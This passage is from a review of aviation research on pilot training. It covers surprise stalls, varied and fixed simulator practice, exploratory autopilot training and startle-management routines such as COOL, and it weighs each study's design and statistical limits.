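Before any of that stall practice, Schroeder and colleagues surprised the airline pilots with a stall. Each pilot had just had a briefing that included the recovery procedure. The researchers then asked the pilots to fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington to get used to the simulator, and told them to expect to break off the landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind within five seconds, and the aircraft stalled. With a weaker tailwind, the pilots would have noticed the falling speed and prevented the stall.

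All 45 recovered, and all said they were surprised. Only ten followed the procedure completely. The researchers also counted how many did each part correctly:

- 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped
- 20 pushed the nose down before trying to control the roll
- 23 stayed off the rudder pedals
- 34 used thrust appropriately.

Two pilots from the same airline show how much this matters. One kept pushing until the shaker stopped, never banked more than 15 degrees, and lost 610 feet. The other applied full thrust, raised the nose and pushed only now and then, while rolling from side to side. He reached 73 degrees of bank and lost 1,700 feet after starting about 1,950 feet above the ground. During the recovery he said "get the nose down, get the nose down". Afterwards he told the researchers he had known what to do and could not make himself do it. Results also varied with the simulator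 model, which for each pilot was the one they would later train on. Pilots on the simulator's original model, the gentlest of the three, rolled less, and those on the specific model lost the most height on average.

The scoring was strict, and the situation was somewhat ambiguous because a sudden tailwind is a form of wind shear, for which pilots learn to add thrust. The researchers did not penalise pilots who added thrust before the stall warning. But 26 of the 45 pilots did not keep pushing the control column forward until the stick shaker stopped, which is an error whatever they thought the cause was.

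Schroeder and colleagues attribute the result partly to years of practising the old procedure. That is plausible, although most of the pilots said their airlines no longer stressed losing as little height as possible. The experiment can't separate the effect of old habits from that of surprise, because nobody faced the same stall with a warning. It also doesn't show what practice adds, because the surprise came before the training and the researchers report no second surprise afterwards. It is mainly useful as a baseline, showing that experienced pilots mostly didn't follow the procedure even though they had heard it explained shortly before.

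### The same stall, with and without warning

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) added the missing comparison between expected and surprise stalls. The study used a simulator at TNO, a Dutch research institute, that could reproduce more of a stall's motion than a normal one. Twenty airline pilots, none with air force or aerobatic experience, practised eight recoveries with an instructor and had to repeat the last until they did it properly, which took two or three attempts on average. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and the researchers balanced the order across the pilots.

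In the expected version, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would follow a landmark. In the surprise version, they said that a new part of the session had begun, about the illusions pilots can have when they lose track of which way is up. Just before the landmark, they asked the pilot to read a sickness scale beside the throttles. While the pilot was looking away, a tailwind took 75 knots off the speed in five seconds and the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up (trim holds the controls in position so the pilot doesn't have to).

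| Pilots out of 20 who... | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| disconnected the automatic thrust before moving the controls | 11 | 6 |
| pushed the nose down before making large corrections to the roll | 16 | 6 |
| pushed promptly and kept the warning from coming back | 10 | 5 |
| used the trim to help push the nose down | 9 | 3 |

All four differences were statistically significant. No pilot followed more of the steps when surprised, and 14 followed fewer. Performance fell most on pushing forward before rolling, where instinct also interferes most because a dropping wing is hard to ignore. One pilot who had done everything right in the expected stall pushed fully forward and rolled fully against the drop at the same time when surprised.

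All the pilots recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet in the surprise stall and 1,508 in the expected one. They took 4.1 seconds to first react to the surprise stall and 2.0 to the expected one, but some of the extra time came from looking away, which may also explain some of the errors. The researchers argued that the distraction was realistic, and several pilots agreed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of surprise.

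The pilots' ratings help explain why they had difficulty. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what is happening, while startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. On a scale of 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 in the unexpected stall and their startle at 4.3. Their anxiety and the rise in their heart rate did not differ significantly between the expected and unexpected stalls. Landman and colleagues think the pilots had the wrong frame, the mental picture that guides what a person notices and how they interpret it, and had to replace it before the procedure came to mind. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" and "had to switch". If Landman and colleagues are right, learning to stay calm would address only part of the problem.

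These results may understate the effect of surprise, because the pilots had practised stalls minutes earlier and had probably not forgotten anything. But half of them did not meet the standard for pushing promptly even when they knew the stall was coming, so they were far from fully proficient. Landman and colleagues say that full proficiency might make the skill resistant to surprise, which their experiment could not test.

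### Does flying through the alarms teach the wrong habit?

Before a pilot can practise recovering from a full stall, someone has to put the simulator into one. If the pilot does it, they must ignore the low-speed alert, the stick shaker and the shaking of the aircraft, which are the signs that should prompt an immediate response. Some training experts fear negative transfer, in which training makes people worse at the real task than no training would. Others think that pilots can easily tell an exercise from a real flight, and that they need to see a stall develop to recognise one.

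*Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), a TNO study that the FAA published, tested this with 40 pilots from one airline. The pilots practised 12 recoveries in about 30 minutes. Half flew into each stall themselves by cutting the thrust and waiting for the agreed sign. The other half took over from a paused simulator. They could look at the instruments and knew which stage of the stall they were in, but had to act as soon as the simulator restarted. All 40 recovered from an announced stall before the training and again at the end.

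Both groups improved. In the announced stall at the end, the pilots lost an average of 2,842 feet, down from 3,232 before the training. They moved the controls more smoothly and finished the recovery about four seconds sooner. They also separated the steps better, pushing 2.5 seconds before they rolled instead of 0.4. But they were not significantly quicker to start pushing or to disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust. Some of the improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator and repeating the same test, and there was no untrained group to show how much.

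The surprise tests came between the training and the final announced stall. If ignoring alarms in training had taught pilots to ignore later ones, the group that flew into the stalls should have reacted more slowly, but it reacted no more slowly to a sudden stall or to a warning that the ground was close. The two groups responded about equally to a false stall warning. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because reaction time was an unreliable measure. The same pilot's times in the two announced stalls were almost unrelated (r = .05). The researchers also calculated that the study had about a one-in-four chance of missing a medium-sized difference. Half an hour of training may be too little to create or remove a bad habit in someone with thousands of hours of flying.

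There were two differences, one in favour of each group. The pilots who flew into the stalls were somewhat better at recognising them. In a quiz of six situations, four pilots from the paused group and none from the other mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, but the overall difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = .07). In the surprise stall, the pilots who had flown in themselves felt more time pressure than they had before the training, by about 20 points out of 100, while the other group did not. Landman and colleagues suspect that pilots who always choose when a stall begins get no practice at being rushed, and they recommend both kinds of exercise. They measured many things without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the group differences are best treated as leads for another experiment.

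The journal version, *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023), adds that the pilots who had flown into the stalls pushed less hard in the surprise stall than the other group did. They may have had better control or been hesitant, and the data can't distinguish the two.

The most worrying result, which had little to do with the comparison, came from the ground-warning test, where pilots had to pull up hard to clear a mountain ridge. Pulling up hard can bring the aircraft close to a stall, and if it stalls, the pilot has to push the nose down before pulling up again. Four pilots set off the stick shaker, three lost height, and two, one from each group, flew into the terrain. The pilots had finished half an hour of stall recoveries minutes before. Two pilots are too few to generalise from, and both reported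 feeling less rested than the others. But they ran into trouble when a stall came up during a different emergency, a combination the training had not included.

### Months later, and in a real aircraft

The regulations treat the skill as lasting 24 months, but none of these three experiments tested it even a day after training. The Illinois students' forgetting after four months is a reason for concern. Stall recovery may last better than most procedures, though, because it is short and its steps follow logically from one another, particularly if instructors explain why pushing comes first. Airlines could check this cheaply by opening each pilot's next recurrent session with an unannounced stall, before any briefing.

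All three experiments also took place entirely in simulators. A pilot who first meets violent shaking and strong forces in the air is surprised both by the stall and by how different it feels from the exercise. The European requirement for upset training in an aeroplane addresses the forces and some of the fear. A small aerobatic aircraft doesn't stall like an airliner, though, so pilots need the simulator as well.

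Accident records are unlikely to show whether the 2019 rule worked. US passenger airlines had no fatal stall accident in the ten years between the Colgan crash and the deadline, so the absence of one since then would be weak evidence for full-stall training. The record before 2019 might be partly due to earlier changes by airlines, such as dropping the old emphasis on height, or to luck. Airlines routinely record flight data, and the rate of stall warnings and pilots' responses to them would make it possible to tell much sooner than the number of crashes would.

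### A rule that depends on recognition

In Rasmussen's terms, UPRT mostly teaches rule-based behaviour: if the aircraft has stalled, push, roll, then adjust the thrust. This rule has an advantage over most emergency procedures because it depends on the state of the aircraft, not on what went wrong. It would work after blocked airspeed probes, a trim fault, ice, a strong gust or a failure no designer anticipated, provided the controls still work. So the training can help with some unanticipated failures even though pilots rehearse an anticipated state.

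That only helps pilots who realise that they have stalled, and this seems to be the weak step. Landman's pilots could follow much of the procedure when they expected a stall and much less of it when they were thinking about something else. The crew of Air France 447 never named the problem despite the stall warning. Nearly all of Casner's pilots did lower the nose when the warning came, but people in a simulator may half expect trouble. But Schroeder's pilot who told himself to get the nose down had recognised the stall and still couldn't act, which suggests that some pilots also need to practise the push itself more.

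Instructors can train recognition more directly. According to Aerospace America, the training company FlightSafety begins its full-stall course by teaching pilots to tell a stall from wind shear, the wake of another aircraft and the shaking caused by flying too fast, sometimes with only four or five seconds to decide. Varying when and how the stalls occur may also help, since a pilot who knows a stall is coming doesn't need to recognise it.

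Even a perfect stall recovery only restores normal flight. The pilot still has to find the failure that led to the stall, which takes a different kind of skill. On Qantas 32, the aircraft stayed under control throughout, and nearly all of the crew's work was finding out what had failed.

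## Does unpredictable practice help with failures nobody rehearsed?

Airline pilots who had practised stall recovery minutes earlier still left out steps when a stall took them by surprise. Instructors could make practice less predictable by changing the type, timing and details of the failure from one attempt to the next. In the best experiment on this approach, pilots who trained with varied failures coped much better with a new combination of failures than pilots who repeated the same exercises in a fixed order. But the new failures closely resembled the ones they had practised. When the same pilots met an unrelated fault, the kind of practice they had done made no significant difference.

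### Emergencies that every airline pilot rehearses

A year before their study of manual flying, Casner and Geven published an experiment with Kent Williams on how well emergency training carries over. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a full simulator and gave them three emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly: a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form used in training and in a form that training does not normally use.

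All 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the emergencies took unfamiliar forms, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Their responses varied much more from pilot to pilot, and some pilots didn't recognise what was happening. Pilots with more flying hours did no better, although a group of 18 could only reveal a large effect of experience.

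Geven reasoned that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that routine drills leave this out. Recognition also seemed to be the weak step in the surprise stalls.

The lack of warning and the unfamiliar circumstances changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from each. The pilot in the other seat was working with the researchers and acted only when asked, so a real colleague might have caught some of the errors. The results show that standard drills transfer poorly, but they don't show whether variable practice transfers better, because all the pilots had learned in much the same way.

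### Why variation should help, and what it costs

There are three ways to make practice less predictable, and each should help for a different reason.

- **Say less beforehand.** Pilots who don't know what will fail have to look for evidence, form an explanation and check it, as they would in a real emergency.
- **Change the details.** If the left engine fails every time, a pilot can learn to press the right rudder pedal. If either engine may fail, the pilot has to learn to press the pedal on the side of the working engine. Features that don't matter keep changing, so the ones that do are easier to spot.
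- **Mix the types of problem.** Pilots who have just handled three engine failures will try the same solution on the fourth. When the type changes, they have to match the solution to the problem. Mathematics teachers mix their exercises for the same reason, because pupils facing a page of identical problems know the method before they read the question.

In an overview of their research on surprise, Landman, Groen and colleagues argue that unpredictable, varied and exploratory training gives pilots a wider range of frames for understanding a situation. If so, a surprised pilot should find it easier to replace a wrong frame with a better one.

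Trainees take longer to work out what is happening in unpredictable practice than in a fixed drill. They also make more mistakes and repeat the correct response fewer times in the same number of simulator hours. An instructor who judges the training by how smoothly the session went would probably prefer the fixed drill. Unpredictable problems can also be too hard for beginners, who may learn nothing from a problem if they can't solve any part of it.

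### Thirty minutes of engine and rudder failures

In 2018, Landman's group tested variable practice with 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The cockpit resembled an airliner's, but the simulator behaved like a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engine propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to the pilots.

The researchers chose this aircraft because pilots can understand the effects of an engine failure from a few principles. Each propeller blows air over the wing behind it, which adds lift, so when one engine fails, the aircraft turns and rolls towards that engine. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can't overcome the imbalance if the working engine is at high power, and adding power makes the imbalance worse. The safer options are to keep the speed up or to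 use less power and make a steeper landing.

Both groups of ten flew 14 practice runs in about 30 minutes. Six were take-offs with an engine failure. In the other eight, the pilots flew low along the runway with either a rudder failure or an engine failure. The researchers also taught both groups to make up for a faulty rudder by setting the two engines to different power levels.

The fixed-practice group flew all the runs of one kind before moving on to the next, mostly as exact repetitions. An instructor told these pilots in advance what would fail and how to respond and, for take-offs, when it would fail. The varied-practice group flew the runs in pairs, and the type of failure changed from pair to pair. Before the first run of a pair, these pilots knew only that something would fail. Afterwards, the instructor explained what had failed and how to respond, and they flew the second run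 with different details. The researchers varied the moment of failure, the side of the failed engine and the wind, and added turbulence and poor visibility to some runs.

The varied-practice pilots took longer to name the failures during training, as expected, because the fixed-practice pilots already knew what they were. They were still slower the second time a rudder failure came up, but they had caught up by the second engine failure in the low passes. Three of the varied-practice pilots lost roll control at some point during practice. The two groups enjoyed the session equally and rated it close to the top of the scale.

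### A related failure and an unrelated one

The researchers then gave all the pilots two surprise tests. The first was unrelated to the practice. From liftoff, the displayed airspeed fell further below the true airspeed by one knot every second. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the display with the aircraft's attitude, rate of climb or ground speed.

The second test required the pilots to apply the principles they had practised in a new combination. They took off from a different airport, with a shorter runway and a crosswind, and had to fly a circuit and land. During take-off, the right engine gradually lost power until it produced 40% of its thrust. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, after which the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable. Finally, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures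 separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both at once.

| | Varied practice | Fixed practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Related test: engine and rudder** | | |
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage flown with the engines at usefully different power | 46% | 18% |
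| Time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| **Unrelated test: false airspeed** | | |
| Time to name the fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' test gives p = .002, and Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives about .005. The size of the benefit is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 87 percentage points.

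The fixed-practice pilots' errors suggest gaps in what they had learned. Three added power when they lost control of the roll, and two kept more engine power on the wrong side throughout the last stage. The varied-practice pilots also rated the failures as easier to understand than the fixed-practice pilots did.

The groups did not differ significantly on the false airspeed (p = .26), which narrows down what the varied practice had taught. If it had made pilots calmer in general, or better at investigating whatever goes wrong, they should have found the airspeed fault sooner too. They would probably also have found it sooner if the varied-practice group had simply contained better pilots. The groups also did not differ on a separate test of manual skill, in which pilots landed without a working rudder before and after the practice.

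The most likely explanation is that varied practice taught the pilots how uneven power, speed and the controls affect one another, which they could then apply to a case they had not seen. Their clearest advantage was in dealing with the consequences of a failure. Even in the related test they weren't faster at naming the engine failure. They named the rudder failure sooner on average (11 seconds against 24), but the difference was not significant, and eight of the 20 pilots never named it correctly.

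The experiment can't rule out that varied practice improves diagnosis in general. For the airspeed fault, the confidence interval runs from pilots being about 15 seconds slower after varied practice to being about 51 seconds faster. A 51-second gain would matter a great deal in an emergency. A larger experiment, preferably with several unrelated faults, would be needed to tell whether there is any gain.

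There are also reasons to be cautious about the related test. The right engine failed in that test, but the fixed group had practised with a failed right engine only in take-offs that they had to abort. The varied group had flown on with one in four runs. A fixed programme that covered both sides equally might have narrowed the gap. Covering more cases is part of the point of variation, but a pilot who has already practised with the same engine failed needs less understanding to cope. The researchers also varied the information, the details and the order together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

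The experiment compared two groups with equal practice time, a strength that most research on this kind of training lacks. But the pilots practised for only half an hour, too little to become proficient, and took the tests in the same session. They had also just flown 14 runs in which something failed, so they almost certainly expected more failures. Variable practice might be more valuable after several months, if pilots remember principles longer than memorised steps, but the experiment did not test that.

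### Exploring an autopilot with and without hints

The varied-practice pilots had a chance to work out each failure before anyone explained it. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) looked at how much help people need while they do this. The study used exploratory training, in which trainees investigate realistic problems themselves instead of starting from an instructor's solution.

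An autopilot can do the same job in several modes, each of which depends on different sensors. If the tube that measures airspeed is blocked, the mode that climbs at a chosen speed goes wrong, but the mode that climbs at a chosen number of feet per minute still works. A pilot who understands these links can use the autopilot's errors to work out which sensor has failed and which modes are still safe.

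The 45 participants were private and commercial pilots qualified to fly on instruments, but not to fly airliners. They all had the same short lesson on the autopilot and then two hours of simulator training, which included five failures. They flew each failure twice. Before the second attempt, everyone received an explanation of the problem and its solution. The three groups of 15 differed only in what they learned before or during the first attempt:

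- One group heard the explanation in advance.
- One group had to investigate without help.
- One group investigated but received two hints, such as a suggestion to look at the information on the other screen.

In the tests that followed, pilots who had trained with hints diagnosed 74% of failures correctly, compared with 51% for those who had explored alone and 49% for those who had heard the answer first. Both differences were statistically significant. Withholding the answer was therefore not enough to improve diagnosis. Without hints, pilots may have searched so widely that they often missed what the exercise was meant to teach.

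Both groups that explored took about two minutes on average to select the best mode still working, compared with about two and a half minutes for the group that heard the answers. The difference was significant for the pilots who explored alone, but just missed significance for those with hints after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Four of the six test flights involved failures that the pilots had not practised. The pilots diagnosed these about as well as the two practised failures, and the researchers concluded that the training had transferred. That seems right, but the new failures were fairly similar to the practised ones. For instance, pilots who had practised with a failure of the motor that moves the elevator were tested on a failure of the motor that rolls the aircraft. The researchers had also expected exploration to help more with new failures than with practised ones, but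 found no sign that it did.

The scoring was also generous, since pilots got credit for naming the failed part or for describing what the autopilot could no longer do. The reported percentages make sense only if each pilot had seven diagnoses to make, but the paper describes six test flights, so some detail of the scoring is missing.

The groups did not differ significantly on a multiple-choice quiz about how the autopilot worked. The typical pilot got six or seven of the ten questions right, whatever their training. An organisation that checked understanding with a written test would have missed the benefit. People can know which instruments rely on a computer but be unable to work out from odd readings which computer has failed.

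Training improved diagnosis in Van Leeuwen's experiment but not in the 2018 airspeed test. Both results fit the idea that people get better at the kind of reasoning they practise, in the system where they practise it. Van Leeuwen's pilots had practised reasoning from symptoms to a failed sensor, and their test required the same kind of reasoning on the same system. The 2018 pilots had practised controlling an aircraft with uneven thrust, which taught them little about checking an airspeed display.

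The 2024 experiment is similarly limited as evidence of lasting skill, because the test came straight after the training. Two hours was also too short for some pilots, who struggled to choose suitable modes even before anything failed. Several participants thought exploratory training would be useful as long as it did not come too early. That fits the evidence on hints, and suggests teaching the basic functions first and then letting pilots investigate failures with decreasing help.

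### Is coping with the unexpected a skill of its own?

There is some support for the idea that training can help pilots with any surprise. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a 2005 study by Janeen Kochan in which pilots handled unexpected events in a Learjet fitted out as a flying simulator. Knowledge of flying made no significant difference to how well they coped, but good judgement did, even among pilots who knew less. Judgement here meant skill at using what they knew to predict the consequences of an event. NLR concluded that almost anything can cause a surprise, so training that covers only particular events won't prepare pilots for new ones.

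Kochan's result shows that some pilots handle surprises better than others, but it does not show that a course can make the weaker pilots better at it. She also found that judgement and knowledge interacted, so NLR recommends teaching judgement through realistic flying problems. This ties the supposedly general skill to particular systems.

Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) are more sceptical in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA. Like Bainbridge, they argue that nobody can train directly for an unknown event, and that if someone did, the pilot's response would only be a trained one. They also cite a warning that people who adapt well in one situation may not do so in another. Their first argument is weaker than it seems, because an unknown event can still involve familiar principles. Nobody had trained the Qantas 32 crew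 for the combination of damage they faced, but they could work out why moving fuel through a damaged system was risky.

Pilots describe something similar. For *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022), two researchers interviewed 50 US airline pilots about unexpected events. The pilots said that when no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew, used their knowledge of the aircraft's systems or drew on a similar experience. One had recognised the source of some smoke as an electrical fire because of an earlier electrical fire. These accounts suggest that variety helps by giving people more cases to compare a new one with. But they are recollections, and the researchers did not measure how the pilots performed. The pilots also thought they generally handled unexpected events well, but Casner's 18 pilots would probably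 have said the same before they entered the simulator.

More recent work has added detail about surprises but little about how to train for them. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, gave 27 Chinese trainee pilots an instrument failure and a stall in a simulated single-engine Cessna. The trainees strayed further from their assigned speed, height and heading in the stall than in the instrument failure. Some of that was inevitable, since a stall changes an aircraft's speed and height whatever the pilot does. In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and an engine failure disrupted their flying much more than an instrument fault did.

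Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity protects pilots, and recommend practice on more than one type of aircraft. The recommendation is reasonable, but the two experiments differed in the emergency as well as the aircraft, and neither compared different kinds of training. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (*Human Factors*, 2026) covers the same questions as the FAA interviews, including which events surprise pilots most, how pilots manage those events and how training could improve.

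### Evidence-based training

Airlines could make practice more varied through an existing programme, evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (a UN agency) set out in a manual in 2013. It assesses pilots on eight broad competencies: applying procedures, flying by hand, managing the automation, communication, leadership and teamwork, workload management, situation awareness, and problem solving and decision making.

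Examiners can vary the emergency when they assess a competency, because a competency isn't tied to a particular emergency. An examiner checking how pilots respond to an engine failure at a set speed needs to give them all the same failure, but an examiner assessing problem solving can give one crew a fuel leak and another an electrical fault. European rules also name evidence-based training among the places where airlines should address surprise, along with upset prevention and recovery training (UPRT) and crew resource management, which trains crews to work together.

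Whether airlines get the benefit depends on how they use that freedom. If every crew flies the same new scenario over six months, it will surprise the first crews, but later ones may well have heard about it. Even researchers find it hard to surprise pilots in a simulator. For *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, the researchers chose events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain at first, and included extra ones because they expected many pilots not to be surprised. An airline using variable practice would need a stock of scenarios, and instructors with time to explain each one afterwards.

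There is limited evidence that varied airline programmes work. NLR warned in 2018 that knowledge of how to train airline pilots effectively for startle and surprise was limited. In 2022, Hancock and colleagues reported a concern that no study designed for the purpose had confirmed the value of Europe's resilience training, which aims to help crews adapt when events go beyond their procedures. That concern was about resilience training within crew resource management. Evidence-based training has similar aims, but the concern doesn't settle how well it works.

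Airlines could test this much as they could test stall recovery, by randomly assigning crews to varied or fixed versions of the same exercises and then opening the next recurrent session with a surprise combination of failures that nobody had practised. The test should include one fault related to the exercises and at least one unrelated fault, because testing only related faults could make the training look more general than it is.

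Repetition still has a place. Hancock and colleagues cite advice that pilots should overlearn their recovery responses, so that they can carry them out with little conscious effort, and also learn the cues for using them. Fixed drills suit the responses, especially when a pilot has only seconds to act, while varied practice is better suited to learning the cues. When a failure leaves more time, recovery depends more on diagnosis, which fault-finding exercises also aim to teach. Researchers have tested some of these exercises in simulated process plants.

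## Do techniques for managing startle improve diagnosis?

European airlines have to prepare their pilots for startle and surprise, and some now teach a short routine to use after any unexpected event. The pilot takes a breath and calls out what the instruments show before working out what to do. The routines take a few hours to teach, and most pilots like them. In the most informative trial, pilots with a routine made better decisions as the emergency went on, but they were no better than other pilots at identifying the fault, and they flew worse in the first moments.

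### How startle and surprise disrupt thinking

The startle reflex begins within about a tenth of a second of a loud bang or a flash. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise and the heart speeds up, and if the threat seems real, the stress continues. According to *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), people can do worse at tasks such as visual matching for up to about half a minute afterwards. Surprise doesn't require a bang or a flash, and it tends to slow the heart. A lightning strike mostly startles pilots, while an airspeed display that slowly drifts from the true speed mostly surprises them.

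Annemarie Landman's group combined the two in a model published in 2017. When something doesn't fit a pilot's frame, or mental picture of the situation, the pilot has to find one that explains it, which psychologists call reframing. This takes effort. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* that stress makes it harder by taking up working memory and drawing attention towards the threat, away from a deliberate search for information. Pilots may then cling to the wrong frame, or lose track of what any of the readings mean.

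In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulator, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a blank main display. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. After each scenario they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5. After allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios, the researchers found that responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, while surprise made no significant difference.

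The effect of startle was small. In the engine failure, pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly than in a normal take-off, even after the researchers accounted for startle and surprise, probably because the pilots were busy keeping the aircraft straight. They recovered quickly from the lightning strike, which was the most startling event. Real danger might slow people much more. The experiment also provides little evidence about how surprise affects diagnosis, because telling odd numbers from even ones doesn't require replacing a wrong frame.

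### The routines

European rules require airlines to cover startle and surprise within their existing training programmes. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026), an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), offers one routine as inspiration for airlines, not as regulatory guidance. When NLR asked four large airlines about their training in 2016, two did not specifically address startle and surprise in the simulator. All four taught the theory of stress management, but none had pilots practise techniques such as controlled breathing.

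It is unclear how many accidents such training could prevent. NLR estimated that about 1% of fatal accidents were related to startle or surprise, based on incident reports in which crews mentioned being surprised. Its estimate was 66% when based on the researchers' own judgement of how much perfect training would reduce each type of accident.

NLR worked with the Dutch airline KLM to develop a routine called Unload-Roll-Power. It is named after the steps for recovering an aircraft from an upset, which KLM pilots already knew, and it treats a shock as a "mental upset". In the first step, pilots press their backs into the seat, breathe slowly, relax their muscles and ask how their colleague is. They then say what they see, hear, feel and smell before interpreting any of it. Finally, they look ahead and check for missing information and wrong assumptions. For airlines that don't use those terms,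 NLR suggested Relax-Observe-Confirm, and later versions became known as Reset-Observe-Confirm.

Landman's group devised its own version, COOL, so that it could control exactly what pilots learned:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice any force on the controls.
2. **Observe.** Call out the nose angle, speed, bank, altitude and rate of climb, then anything unusual the aircraft is doing.
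3. **Outline.** Consider what makes sense and what doesn't, and form a diagnosis. If the cause isn't clear, describe how the aircraft is behaving.
4. **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out, which may include testing a control to learn more about the problem.

One pilot used COOL when the displayed airspeed began to fall below the true speed after take-off. The pilot breathed deeply and called out the thrust, rate of climb, flaps and landing gear, breaking off several times to steer the aircraft and hold its altitude. These all looked normal, so the pilot suspected the airspeed indicator. To test it, the pilot tried to bring the aircraft close to a stall, and it was still flying when the display showed 50 knots. The pilot concluded that the display was wrong and flew using known settings for nose angle and thrust. COOL prompted the pilot to gather the evidence, but the pilot had to know already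 that the aircraft couldn't fly that slowly to make the diagnosis.

### What the KLM study measured

NLR tested Unload-Roll-Power on 44 volunteer KLM pilots in 2016 (NLR's summary and EASA's article both give the number as 40). The pilots had 90 minutes in a classroom, then about an hour of simulator coaching. Instructors rated 19 of them before the training, after the classroom session and at the end. The number who called out their observations before interpreting them rose from 8 to 13 to 16, a statistically significant increase overall.

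This result shows that pilots can learn the routine quickly, but not that the routine helps them. Calling out observations is one of its steps, so the instructors were mostly checking whether pilots did what they had just learned. They did not score diagnosis, and they stopped most scenarios before the crew had finished making decisions. The study had no untrained group, and each test used a different emergency, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. The instructors judged that 17 of the 19 pilots stayed calm before the training and 15 after it. Masson's conclusion that training can systematically reduce the effects of startle and surprise therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

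The pilots gave the training 8.3 out of 10, and 39 of the 44 said they would definitely or probably use the technique. Two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had since been startled or surprised in flight, but only one had used the technique to manage it. Seven had used the technique in other situations and found it calming.

### Better decisions without better diagnosis

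Unlike the KLM study, the COOL trial had a comparison group. Landman and colleagues divided 24 airline pilots into two groups of 12, mostly at random. Both groups had the same briefing on startle and surprise and flew the same five practice scenarios in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, but only one group learned COOL. Each pilot then flew alone through four emergencies: a wing flap that stuck on one side, cargo that slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and false airspeed readings.

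| Pilots out of 12 who... | COOL | No routine |
|---|---|---|
| **First response** | | |
| kept the bank below 40 degrees after the flap fault | 8 | 12 |
| kept a safe speed after the flap fault | 7 | 11 |
| kept the nose below 20 degrees when the cargo moved | 2 | 4 |
| **Diagnosis** | | |
| identified the flap fault | 7 | 7 |
| identified the cargo shift | 0 | 0 |
| identified the false stall warning | 11 | 11 |
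| reduced thrust within two minutes of the airspeed fault | 6 | 6 |
| **Decisions** | | |
| avoided extending the faulty flaps further | 8 | 5 |
| prepared to land early, or kept the flaps up, after the cargo shift | 4 | 2 |
| flew higher for safety after the cargo shift | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| left more room for the final approach with false airspeed | 7 | 4 |

On average, the COOL group met 60% of the researchers' standards for good decisions, and the other group met 34% (p = .005). Both groups scored 50% on diagnosis. The COOL group did significantly worse on the first response, scoring 55% compared with 78% (p = .023).

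The trial is weaker evidence on diagnosis than the identical scores suggest. Nobody identified the cargo shift and nearly everybody identified the false stall warning, so only two of the four emergencies could realistically have shown a difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for COOL's effect on the diagnosis score runs from a decrease of about 18 percentage points to an increase of the same size. But the false airspeed was the same fault that pilots faced in the 2018 experiment on varied practice, and neither kind of training clearly helped them find it faster.

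The cargo shift shows how decisions can improve without a diagnosis. Most pilots blamed the elevator or the trim. One COOL pilot, who never worked out the cause, noticed that reducing power helped bring the nose down, so he or she decided to land with the flaps up. A pilot in the other group extended the flaps fully for landing and lost control, and the researchers stopped the run to avoid a crash. Pilots can adjust for a problem they can describe but not explain, and COOL seems to have encouraged this.

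*Startle and Surprise Intervention Training* (Van Middelaar, 2018), a master's thesis at Delft, reports a similar pattern. Pilots who had learned a four-step checklist responded no better to the first upset but significantly better to the second. Van Middelaar also co-wrote the COOL paper, and the thesis appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation. The COOL paper reports that the first responses were worse, rather than just no better, probably because the two accounts scored them differently.

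### Does the routine distract pilots from flying?

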